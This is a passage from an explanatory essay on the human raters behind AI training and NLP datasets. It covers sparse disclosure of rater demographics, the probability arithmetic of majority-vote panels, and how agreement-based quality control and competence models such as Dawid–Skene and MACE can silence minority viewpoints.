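Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not filter its raters by agreement, and it mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This was close to what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive labeling. Anthropic's researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations, but found agreement a poor guide to quality. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between responses was harder. Keeping these workers preserved more of the pool's range of opinion.

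### General statements in place of tables

Google published similar information around this time in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on one of its chatbots. The paper has separate demographic tables for the volunteers who talked with the model and the crowdworkers who labeled its responses for safety, so readers can see where the two groups differed. The researchers acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented and that the raters might not reflect the chatbot's users.

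That openness did not last. Chalkidis examined public documents on six series of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each, including how the company had hired, selected and prepared its raters. Only the early GPT and Claude papers gave demographic figures, and both date from 2022.

For GPT-4 and later models, he found no further information about hiring. Meta said it tested people for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and its own guidelines, but didn't give their number or backgrounds. These tests may have applied only to those who wrote example responses, not to those who chose between responses. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and race for "certain" Gemini projects, but gave no figures and didn't say whether those projects included preference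 ratings. The Gemma and Qwen documents had nothing on the subject.

Anthropic's documents changed in a similar way. By Claude 3, in 2024, the company said it worked with several platforms that engaged and managed the workers, and it listed the kinds of tasks they did. Chalkidis found a similar statement for Claude 4. The 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, still have a section on crowd workers. In a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, Anthropic commits to working with platforms that offer fair pay and safe working conditions. The passage doesn't give the workers' nationalities, ages or education levels. In the Claude Opus 5 card, the section fits on a single page with the start of two others, which leaves little room for a demographic table.

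Fair pay and safe conditions matter to workers, and a promise to provide them is worth publishing, but readers can't learn from it who the workers are. A company could keep that promise with a pool of only American graduates or only Filipino graduates, and the two pools might label a divisive item differently.

Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy as a reason for the change, but he thinks other causes are more likely. Companies now devote their reports to new abilities such as reasoning, they may have little new to say about human feedback, and they increasingly train models on judgments made by other models. He also cites journalists who have reported since 2023 that companies outsource this labor worldwide, mainly to poorer countries. Companies don't acknowledge this in the documents he examined.

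His own account shows how easily sparse records lead to mistakes. He states that 53% of the InstructGPT contractors were based in Southeast Asia, but the published survey table doesn't give country of residence. The 53% is the share who gave their *ethnicity* as Southeast Asian. The only Southeast Asian nationality listed is Filipino, at 22%. The table has no South Asian ethnicity category, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the nearest option.

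### An audit of 2,667 labeling tasks

Academic researchers leave out much of the same information. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract what 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, covering 2,667 labeling tasks, reported about their raters. The demographic shares below, from education onward, are based on the sum of their counts for the earlier and later years.

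| Information about the raters | Share of tasks with it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Education or field of study | 39.9% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% |
| Gender | 6.2% |
| Age | 5.4% |
| Nationality | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% |

The figure for recruitment is less reassuring than it looks, because a paper qualified if it described its raters as crowdworkers, students or the authors themselves, even if it didn't name the platform or country. It is also one of the less reliable figures. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked the model against labels that people had settled on together, it matched them only 59% of the time on recruitment, compared with about 97% for age and gender. Two people working independently agreed on recruitment just 66% of the time, so the papers themselves were often unclear.

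The 39.9% figure for education is almost certainly too high. The researchers told the model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts, assuming someone had checked their qualifications. Experts were the raters in 855 tasks. If the model always followed this rule, only 209 of the 1,064 tasks counted as reporting education would have counted without it. The true rate is then between 7.8% and 39.9%, depending on how many papers gave details about their experts' education.

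Papers reported raters' political orientation for only 15 tasks. Many of the papers covered subjects such as grammar or translation, where a rater's politics may not matter. But even papers on subjective and social language, including hate speech and bias, did not report systematically better overall, though they gave demographics somewhat more often. They also relied more on crowdworkers.

Reporting has improved but started very low. The share of tasks with information on labelers' ages rose from 0.8% in 2018–2021 to 7.3% in 2022–2025. A major group of conferences introduced a checklist on responsible research in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no large jump in overall reporting afterward. Reporting was already rising before the checklist, and it rose more slowly after. Because they searched for papers that mentioned human labeling in the title or abstract, the field may report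 less than their figures suggest.

The raters also changed between the same two periods, with crowdworkers' share of tasks falling from 47% to 25% and experts' share rising from 19% to 37%. A project that hires only specialists will usually exclude people without degrees, which widens an education gap that already existed on Mechanical Turk. Experts were no more common in papers on subjective and social language than in other papers, so the shift may have affected toxicity labels less than medical or legal ones. The audit covers research papers, so it can't show how far commercial vendors have moved in the same direction.

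### What a later user cannot find out

In response to a checklist question about raters' basic demographics, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) reports that none were collected. It instead summarizes a 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk, which found that workers were 75% American, 16% Indian and 51% male. Those figures describe people who used the site seven years earlier. The raters on a single job can also differ sharply from the site's wider workforce, as the 137 raters for Social Chemistry 101 did.

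Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a much better example of disclosure, a dataset of online attacks that Haber and colleagues published in 2023. Its 14 raters came through Upwork. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to answer. Ten were women, eight were under 30, and none was 40 or older. Haber and colleagues also listed the raters' ethnicities and languages and reported that three raters judged each of the 15,000 comments. Anyone who wants to use these labels to moderate comments by older Indonesians can see that none of the raters were that age.

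Without such a record, the usual tests won't reveal the problem. Suppose a pool of young graduates labels both the training comments and the test comments. A classifier that learns their shared opinion will score well even if older people or people without degrees would have answered differently, because both sets of labels contain the same error. OpenAI's second group of contractors was a better test than most because its members had not produced the training data, but they came from the same vendors.

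Comparing two datasets doesn't solve this either, because a user who doesn't know who labeled each one can't tell whether the labels differ because of the workers, the instructions or the dates. The user also can't correct for an imbalance without knowing how large each group of workers was.

When companies reuse one another's data, uncertainty about who the raters were carries over to the new models. Anthropic published about 160,000 of its raters' comparisons, and according to Chalkidis, Meta included them when training the reward models for Llama 2. Some judgments by a small American workforce therefore helped shape another company's chatbot. Meta also collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own but published no rater demographics for them, so developers who build on Llama 2 know far less about Meta's raters than about Anthropic's.

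Readers can answer only some of these questions from a summary table. For *Mintaka* (2022), a dataset of questions written by Turk workers, the researchers invited all 516 writers to take a demographic survey and got 400 responses. They kept no link between each person's survey answers and the questions that person wrote, so a reader can learn that 58% of the respondents were men but not whether men and women wrote different kinds of questions. Without such a link in a toxicity dataset, no one could check whether older raters had been outvoted on particular comments.

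Publishing each rater's background next to their labels would allow that check, but it could expose people in a small pool. Only one of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey was Zimbabwean, so a colleague might identify that person's labels from nationality alone. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive details that a project doesn't need. Dataset makers can reduce the risk by using broad categories, such as region and age band, and linking them to individual labels only if the raters consent.

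## How a group's share of the pool decides the majority label

Most of a pool's members never see any particular item, so even a full record of who is in the pool doesn't directly show how its make-up affected the labels. Suppose one rater in ten belongs to group A, and everyone in A finds a certain comment offensive while nobody else does. The comment's label then depends on how many members of A happen to be on the panel that rates it.

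### The odds of reaching the panel and winning the vote

If each panel is drawn at random from a large pool in which a share *p* of the raters belong to A, each panel member is from outside A with probability 1 − p. A panel of *k* raters therefore has no one from A with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. When p = 0.1 and k = 5, no member of A sees about 59% of comments (0.9⁵).

To win the vote, A needs at least three of the five seats. There are ten ways to pick three seats out of five, so A gets exactly three with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. The chances of four or five seats add less than 0.0005, for a total of 0.9%. For any odd panel size, the chance is a sum known as a binomial tail:

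P(A has a majority) = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i seats out of k.

| A's share of the pool | Outcome | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No one from A on the panel | 73% | 59% | 39% |
| 10% | A has a majority | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | No one from A on the panel | 51% | 33% | 13% |
| 20% | A has a majority | 10% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
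| 30% | No one from A on the panel | 34% | 17% | 4% |
| 30% | A has a majority | 22% | 16% | 9.9% |

As a panel grows, a small group becomes more likely to have a member on it but less likely to make up the majority. In a dataset of 10,000 comments like this one, with A at 10% of the pool and five raters per comment, about 86 comments would get the label A's members wanted. On about 4,000 others, the rest of the panel would outvote one or two members of A.

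Justice Blackmun used the same arithmetic in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether five people were enough for a criminal jury. If 10% of a community share a viewpoint, 28.2% of twelve-member juries would have no one who holds it, compared with 53.1% of six-member juries. A Georgia jury of five had convicted a cinema manager of showing an obscene film, and he argued that five people were too few to judge the community's standards. The Court overturned the conviction.

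A single juror has more influence over a verdict than a single rater has over a label, though. Georgia required a unanimous verdict, so one holdout could block a conviction. Jurors could also try to persuade one another, whereas raters usually vote alone, and a single dissenter on a panel of five doesn't change the majority label.

Real assignment is also less random than these formulas assume. Their *p* should be the group's share of the judgments, which can differ from its share of the people when a few regulars do most of the labeling. When the same five people judge a whole batch, A is absent from either all of its comments or none of them. The average chance that a comment has no rater from A stays the same, but the comments without one are concentrated in certain batches. Small pools change the odds slightly. With two members of A among 20 raters, the chance that a panel of five has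 neither of them is 55% instead of 59%.

### Groups that disagree among themselves

Groups are rarely unanimous. Suppose instead that 80% of A would flag a comment as offensive, and so would 30% of everyone else, group B. A rater drawn at random from the pool then flags it with probability

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Most raters would flag the comment only if A makes up more than 40% of the pool. Raising A's share from 39% to 41% would therefore change the majority's decision from leaving the comment alone to flagging it.

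If groups A and B flag a comment at rates *a* and *b*, half the pool would flag it when A's share of the pool is (0.5 − b)/(a − b). This share is the tipping point for the majority label, and it is larger when A is less united. For example, if 30% of B would flag the comment, the tipping point is 40% when 80% of A would flag it, but 67% when only 60% of A would.

If a majority of each group would choose the same label, the pool's majority will choose it too, whatever the mix of groups. For example, if 90% of group A and 60% of group B would flag a comment, most raters in any mix of the two would flag it. The mix still affects how often a small panel's majority differs from the pool's. This would happen 32% of the time with five raters drawn only from B, and less than 1% of the time with five drawn only from A.

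### What a larger panel can fix

The earlier comment would be flagged by 80% of A and 30% of B. A random rater flags it with probability 40% if the pool is 20% A, and 55% if the pool is 50% A. The table gives the chance that the majority label is "offensive."

| Raters on the panel | Pool is 20% A | Pool is 50% A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 35% | 57% |
| 5 | 32% | 59% |
| 9 | 27% | 62% |
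| 101 | 2% | 84% |

Larger panels reduce sampling error, which brings the label closer to the view of the pool's majority. This widens the gap between the two pools from 15 percentage points with one rater per comment to 82 with 101 raters.

Suppose the target population is half A, so 55% of it would flag the comment. In the pool that is 20% A, only 40% of raters would flag it, which is a composition error of 15 points at every panel size. A panel of five from this pool still gives the population's majority answer 32% of the time, by chance. A panel of 101 does so only 2% of the time, so adding raters makes the label more consistent but also more often wrong.

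This limits what a dataset maker can learn from research on panel size, since a skewed pool could still give stable results as panels grow. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether a language model can stand in for human raters, compared panels of three, five, seven and ten raters on six datasets. The results were stable, and the paper concludes that three raters are enough in practice. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured how sharply raters split into camps, and found that estimates improved little beyond 20 raters per item.

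### Why lopsided pools look reliable

If groups A and B are each unanimous but disagree with each other about a comment, two random raters agree only when they come from the same group. This happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is A's share of the pool. Raters agree 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time in a pool that is 90% B and 10% A, and 50% of the time in an even pool. A dataset maker who evened out the first pool by recruiting more raters from A would see agreement fall and might conclude that the new raters were careless.

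Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. Suppose A flags exactly the comments that B passes, and each group flags half the dataset. Half of all votes are "offensive" whatever the mix of raters, so chance agreement is 0.5. Fleiss' kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64 in the lopsided pool and 0 in the even one.

These are extreme cases. If the groups split on only a fifth of the comments and everyone agreed on the rest, overall agreement would be 96% in the lopsided pool and 90% in the even one. For the comment that 80% of A and 30% of B would flag, raising A's share of the pool from 20% to half changes the majority label from "not flagged" to "flagged", but the chance that two raters agree only falls from 52% to 50.5%.

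### Condorcet's case for the majority

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. His proof assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) applied this reasoning to paid labeling. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of five 32%. The 35% and 32% are also the figures for the 20% pool in the table above, because a typical member of that pool has a 40% chance of giving the answer most of the target population would give.

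*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations. When most raters were right more than half the time, adding raters brought the gap between two categories of items in the majority labels closer to the true gap. Majority voting did not converge on the true gap when the raters were wrong more often than right.

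Condorcet's argument works well for questions such as whether a photo shows a storefront. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) acknowledges that when the truth is clear and nearly everyone agrees, the few raters who disagree were probably not paying attention. The same reasoning applies to labeling under detailed guidelines, where a dissenter may have misapplied a rule.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, jury theorems require a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes. If the offensiveness of a divisive comment is only a matter of each reader's own reaction, there is no single answer for the majority to find, and these theorems don't apply.

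A dataset maker can define the correct label as the one most of the target population would choose, regardless of who is hired to label the data. But if the pool's make-up differs from the population's, a typical rater's chance of choosing that label can fall below one-half. The assumption that raters are competent, meaning more likely than not to give the correct label, then fails.

Someone who believes in moral truths might object that the population could be wrong too. If the comment truly is offensive, most of B has misjudged it, and adding raters from a pool that is mostly B makes the label worse. If it is harmless, most of A has misjudged it, and the same pool tends to label it correctly. Condorcet's theorem does not determine which group is right.

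Raters with similar schooling and experience tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent: if one rater got a comment wrong, the next is more likely to have done so too. A statistician can restore independence by looking at one kind of comment at a time, since separate draws from the pool are independent once the comment is fixed. But then the raters have to be competent on every kind of comment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who are usually right can still be usually wrong about particular kinds of cases. For example, a rater might judge most insults as the target population would but regularly misjudge reclaimed slurs.

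Sheng and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that each rater is equally accurate on every item. In their experiments, they took datasets with known answers, hid the answers and generated votes that were wrong at a fixed rate. That is a reasonable model of people clicking the wrong button, but it leaves out divisive items.

A more cautious version of the theorem lets competence vary from case to case. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off. If a pool leans the same way as the target population on 85% of comments and the opposite way on the rest, a very large panel would get 85% of the labels right, and adding more raters from that pool would not improve the result.

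Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, reviews a variant of Condorcet's theorem for voters whose interests conflict. If each person judges fairly well what is right for them and votes for it, the majority tends to choose what is right for most of the voters. This seems to describe voting on a divisive comment better than the original theorem does, but it makes the right answer depend on who the voters are. It also counts everyone equally, even if an abusive comment does far more harm to the people it targets than to anyone else.

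### A pool that mirrors society still outvotes small groups

Suppose a dataset maker removes composition error completely, so that group A makes up 10% of both the target population and the pool. When only A's members object to a comment, they still lose the vote on 99% of five-person panels, and they lose even more often on larger panels. The label is accurate in the sense that it gives the population's majority answer.

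A representative pool therefore suits someone who wants to know how the public judges a comment, but not someone who wants to know how the comment affects a small group. Fleisig and colleagues argue that diverse recruitment is not enough, because a majority vote ignores differences in how much people know about a comment's context and how much the resulting classifier will affect them. *When the Majority is Wrong* adds that members of the group a comment targets often disagree with most of the comment's raters.

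In real panels, majority labels fit some raters much better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examined a dataset in which 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. About a third of them had very low agreement with the majority label, even though each person's vote counted toward it. Average agreement with the majority label, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters.

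That gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The statistical test also seems to have used 2,390 scores, more than the number of raters, so the difference may be less certain than it looks. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant. The raters were labeling sentiment, and the gap could be larger or smaller for offensive language.

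Simulations can isolate the effect of the vote because the researchers know each group's true opinion. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five votes. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting still recovered the majority's opinion but increasingly missed the minority's. Methods that give more weight to raters who seem reliable were no better at recovering the minority's opinion.

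One alternative is to estimate a separate label for each group, but this requires enough votes from each. When the minority made up 30% of the simulated pool, Ivey and colleagues' method needed five raters per item to recover the minority's opinion with 92% accuracy. When the minority made up 10%, it needed more than 15. The panel formula helps to explain the difference. Five raters from the 30% pool include 1.5 minority members on average, and it takes 15 raters from the 10% pool to match that. Even with 15 raters, about 21% of items in the 10% pool get no minority rater, compared with 17% in the 30% pool with five. The researchers advise dataset makers to ensure that each group covers enough items, not just to buy more votes.

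*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rules that each demographic group seems to follow when it marks content as unsafe. Most groups had rules that caught content the majority had labeled safe. The paper suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to a model of the majority's judgments, so that a small group's objection would count even when the majority outvotes it.

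The rules in these models can only make content count as more unsafe. They would help a group that recognizes an insult other people miss, but not people who use a reclaimed slur among themselves, because their complaint is that the majority has labeled harmless posts as toxic.

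## How quality control mistakes a small group for careless workers

A rater who is outvoted on one comment can still vote on the next, unless quality control removes her from the pool. Many dataset makers judge raters by how often they agree with other people, and a member of a small group will agree less often, even if she works carefully.

In a hypothetical pool, three raters each judge whether the same 1,000 comments are offensive. Most of the pool finds 200 of them offensive, and this is the consensus. Ada belongs to a small group, A, whose members find another 200 offensive. She reads every comment carefully and matches the consensus on 800, or 80%. Ben belongs to the large group. He reads 900 comments and clicks at random on the other 100, so he matches the consensus on about 950, or 95%. Cal reads nothing, clicks "not offensive" every time and also matches on 800.

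If most raters belonged to A, Ada would score 100%, Ben 77% and Cal 60%.

### Location, language and past approval

Some quality control rules exclude people before they have judged anything. Leonardelli and colleagues wanted native English speakers in the United States to label their tweets, reasonably assuming that others would miss slang and political references. That rule also excludes an immigrant who has read American social media every day for ten years, though she may belong to the target population and may be the person a comment insults.

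Dataset makers also recruit narrowly when slang matters less. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) used about 100 raters to judge whether actions in invented scenarios broke moral rules. Ninety percent of them were in the United States, and the rest were in other English-speaking countries.

Equipment can exclude people without any written rule. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, cites an estimate that about 60% of potential workers in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most labeling tasks are unusable.

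Requesters on Mechanical Turk could also screen workers by their record. A requester could reject an answer and refuse to pay for it, which lowered the worker's approval rate, and other requesters could require a minimum rate. This is a fair test of quality only if the rejected work was bad. If earlier requesters had rejected every answer that differed from the majority's, Ben would just meet a 95% minimum and Ada, at 80%, would be far below it. A real gap would probably be much smaller, because few requesters would reject work that strictly and many jobs contain no divisive items.

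The threat of rejection can also change workers' answers. Munir and colleagues describe studies of workers in poorer countries who set aside their own views and gave the answers they guessed the requester wanted, because they feared losing their pay. If Ada does this, she still appears in the pool's demographic records, but her opinion is missing from the labels.

### Test questions and who writes the answer key

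Once raters start work, dataset makers often mix in questions whose answers they already have, to check the raters' work. This works well when the answer is a fact, but for offensiveness somebody has to decide what the right answer is. Leonardelli and colleagues used tweets on which three linguists agreed, and OpenAI's hiring test for the InstructGPT contractors used the researchers' own labels.

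Suppose a dataset maker draws ten test questions at random from the 1,000 comments, uses the consensus labels as the answer key and requires seven correct answers. Ada would fail about 12% of the time and Ben about 0.1% of the time. Ada would fail less often on a longer test with the same 70% cutoff, because she agrees with the consensus on 80% of comments, but nearly every member of a group that differed from the consensus on 40% of comments would fail.

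Choosing test questions on which people agree strongly reduces this problem without removing it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied whether a language model's suggestions influence raters. Their 410 raters marked the themes in quotes from community conversations, including a set about health and vaccines in New York. The researchers first had 15 people label a sample of the New York quotes, then picked four questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed to check whether later raters understood the task.

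The later raters failed 11.6% of these checks. But one or two of the original 15 raters, or 7% to 13%, had given the "wrong" answer to each question, so the new raters would have failed at about this rate if they had answered like the first 15. Some of the failures were probably due to carelessness, but the rate can't show how many. Schroeder and colleagues used the failure rate mainly to see whether the suggestions made people less attentive, and found no significant change. A dataset maker who removed people for failing such questions would be taking a bigger risk, because some of those removed might have been attentive raters who shared the minority's view.

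### Removing the raters who disagree most

A dataset maker can calculate how often each rater agreed with the others and remove those who agreed least. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) points out that this always raises the agreement score, whether or not the removed raters did poor work. There is also no natural place to stop, since the dataset maker could keep removing the rater who disagrees most until only one is left.

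The people who make quality control decisions can't always tell dissent from bad work. In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang interviewed 16 machine learning practitioners and surveyed 44. Many had a nuanced idea of rater diversity but rarely planned for it, partly because they couldn't see whom their vendors hired. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the practitioners tended to treat diversity as a source of variability to correct, and blamed disagreement on poor work or even poor work ethics.

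In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) examined how much of the dissent in two datasets of posts labeled for sexism was poor work. An expert reviewed 100 disputed posts from each dataset and judged whether the least popular label had a sensible justification or was just noise. The expert found 69% of the disagreements valid in one dataset and 76% in the other. The researchers did not remove any raters themselves.

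Those percentages probably overstate how often people held different opinions about sexism. In the second dataset, raters had to choose one detailed category, and most of the valid disagreements arose because more than one fitted. For example, a post could be both dehumanizing and full of slurs. But the least popular labels were often the more specific ones. Five categories that are easy to overlook, including threats and backhanded compliments, made up 26% of the labels when Pandya and colleagues took the least popular choice, compared with 11% under majority voting. Deleting the raters who most often chose these categories would make the dataset tidier but leave even fewer examples of those kinds of sexism.

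Low agreement is also a poor way to find people like Cal. Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues analyzed about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, each with ten judgments, in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (2018). Most of the apparent spammers always gave the same non-toxic rating. Since the majority found most comments non-toxic, these raters made agreement look higher than it was. After the researchers removed 50 suspected spammers, only 0.09% of the raters, about four out of 4,301, always agreed with the majority. A rule that treats every departure from the majority as an error would therefore count errors against almost every rater.

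### Dawid–Skene: estimating labels and error rates together

Some dataset makers keep all the raters but give more weight to those who seem reliable. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to work out patients' true responses from several recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Without the true answers, they couldn't simply score the people who had recorded them. Their method is a *competence model*, which estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together:

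1. Guess every item's label, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the guessed labels and calculate the rater's error rates. For yes/no items there are two, the rate of saying "no" when the label is yes and the rate of saying "yes" when it is no.
3. Estimate every label again, counting a vote for more if it comes from a rater with low error rates. The new estimate is a probability, such as a 90% chance that the comment is offensive.
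4. Go back to step 2 with the new estimates, and repeat until they stop changing.

The table of a rater's error rates is called a *confusion matrix*. In a simpler version, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2018) calls the one-coin model, each rater has a single chance *p* of being right, whatever the true answer. If both answers are equally common, step 3 is then a vote in which each person has a weight equal to the log-odds of being right:

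weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Ada's 80% gives her a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and Ben's 95% gives him ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Ben's vote therefore counts for more than two votes like Ada's, even though he left a tenth of the comments unread.

Weighting the votes can reverse the few that group A wins. On a panel with three careful members of A and two raters like Ben, a plain majority vote gives the label A's members want. With weights, they lose by 4.16 to 5.89. Suppose A makes up a fifth of the pool and everyone else is like Ben. Leaving aside Ben's random clicks, A's answer wins on 5.8% of divisive comments under a plain majority vote, but on only 0.7% with the weights, because A's members then need four of the five seats.

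If half the comments were divisive, Ada would match the consensus 50% of the time and her weight would be ln(1) = 0, the same as for someone who chose labels by flipping a coin. If more than half were divisive, her weight would be negative, and the model would count her "offensive" label as evidence that a comment is harmless.

The full model, with two error rates per rater, describes Ada better but gives the same result. She flags 200 of the 800 comments that the consensus calls harmless and misses none that it calls offensive. The model counts those 200 flags as errors, a false-alarm rate of 25%, though Ada would say she had noticed insults. Her "offensive" vote therefore multiplies the odds that a comment is offensive by 1/0.25 = 4, while a "not offensive" vote from Ben divides them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Three votes like Ada's multiply the odds by 64, and two like Ben's divide them by 361.

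*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the method's two assumptions. Each rater's error rates are the same for all items with the same true label, and different raters' errors are independent given the true label. Ada violates the first assumption because she matches the consensus on every ordinary comment and on no divisive one. She and the other members of A also violate the second, since they depart from the consensus on exactly the same comments.

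*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends the independence assumption on the grounds that crowdworkers generally don't know one another and often live far apart. That is a good reason to think they aren't copying each other's answers, but two people who have never met can still object to the same comment because they both grew up hearing the insult it contains.

### What MACE changes

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) uses a simpler model of rater error. It assumes that on each item, a rater either gives the true label or "spams," answering without regard to the truth. A spamming rater follows a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option or choosing at random. MACE estimates each rater's habit and *competence*, the probability that the rater isn't spamming on a given item.

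Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that people who try can still be wrong, but they left this out of MACE to keep the model simple and focused on answers unrelated to the correct one. MACE therefore has no category for a careful person who disagrees, such as Ada. It would estimate her competence at about 75%, as if she had ignored a quarter of the comments and clicked "offensive" on those. Ben's competence would be about 90%.

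MACE works well when a task has right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks with expert answers. In one, raters judged whether one sentence followed from another. MACE's competence scores had a 0.91 correlation with the raters' accuracy, compared with 0.78 for plain agreement and 0.70 for Cohen's kappa. MACE also got 93% of the labels right, compared with 90% for majority voting.

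Those results don't hold for groups with different opinions. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, who designed NUTMEG to separate group disagreement from spam, MACE's competence scores correlated with raters' true reliability at only 0.58 on average.

### Trying the filters on known spammers

Simulations can only include the kinds of spam that researchers think of, so Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for datasets that still contained the answers of people identified as spammers. They considered 22 and could use two. In one, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of them (15%) were marked as spammers. In the other, 207 Turk workers answered 16 opinion questions about crowdwork, and 40 (19%) were marked as spammers.

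The researchers ranked the raters by MACE competence, by average kappa with the other raters, and by CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but adjusts for ambiguous items. They then removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked raters and checked how many raters each cutoff correctly classified as spammers or genuine.

On the survey of Turk workers, no method scored better at any cutoff than removing nobody. Removing more spammers than genuine raters would have improved the score, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were genuine. On the chatbot data, MACE and kappa did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. Removing more people moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters.

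Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. When the researchers added artificial spammers who clicked at random, Kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all found them fairly well. Kappa and CrowdTruth missed artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer, while MACE found them in the chatbot data but not in the survey.

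Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues recommend using these methods to remove fewer than 5% of raters. That protects dissenters but leaves most of the spam in place. In the chatbot data, 5% is six people, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain. Two datasets are also limited evidence for a general cutoff. The spammer labels came from the dataset makers' checks, which could have wrongly flagged some honest dissenters.

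### Dropping disputed items

A dataset maker can also keep the raters and drop the items they disagreed on. The makers of nine hate speech datasets covered in the survey by Wang and colleagues did this. The practice assumes that a disputed item is a bad item. It is reasonable to drop a comment that makes no sense without its context, but the same rule removes comments that everyone understood and two groups judged differently.

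Keeping only comments with unanimous labels also removes a small group's objections unevenly. Suppose group A makes up a fifth of the pool, and five careful raters judge each of 1,000 comments. All raters agree on 800 of the comments, so those survive. Only A's members consider the other 200 harmful. About 134 of these get raters from both groups and are dropped, along with A's objections. The other 66 survive, nearly always labeled harmless because no member of A rated them.

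Filtering items this way makes a dataset's labels look more widely shared. If a second pool made up entirely of A's members relabeled every item, it would agree with about 81% of the original majority labels but 92% of the labels that survived the filtering.

The risk of mistaking a small group for careless workers matters when interpreting a check on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its makers wanted to test whether language models understand basic values that people share, so they dropped contested scenarios. They later had ten Mechanical Turk workers in India relabel each short test scenario from the part on everyday morality. The majority label from these workers matched the American label 93.9% of the time, and the makers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences.

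Few datasets have had such a check, and the result is good evidence that the remaining labels are not peculiar to American workers. It can't show how often Indian and American workers would disagree about moral scenarios in general, because the contested scenarios had already been removed. Similarly, a high score on ETHICS shows that a model can handle clear cases, which fits the dataset's purpose, but it doesn't measure moral judgment on disputed questions.

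Other dataset makers have kept the hard cases. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* has a separate set of deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Its raters could answer "Unsure." All three agreed on about 70% of the questions about broken rules in these scenarios, compared with 83% in the clear ones. *TAPE* (2022), a collection of Russian language tests, set a minimum confidence score for its labels but exempted moral concepts such as justice because they were too subjective. Its raters still had to get more than half of the control questions right.

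### What happens without any filtering

Spam is still harmful. Some workers click through tasks as fast as they can because they are paid per task, and others use software to answer for them. Hovy and colleagues note that if several spammers on a panel always choose the first option, the majority label can be wrong.

Spam can also hurt small groups. Suppose 55% of honest raters would flag a comment, mainly because A's members object to it. If 15% of the pool, like Cal, always click "not offensive," only 47% of the pool will flag it (0.85 × 0.55), and the typical label changes to "not offensive." In this case, keeping every rater for fear of silencing A would remove A's objection from the label.

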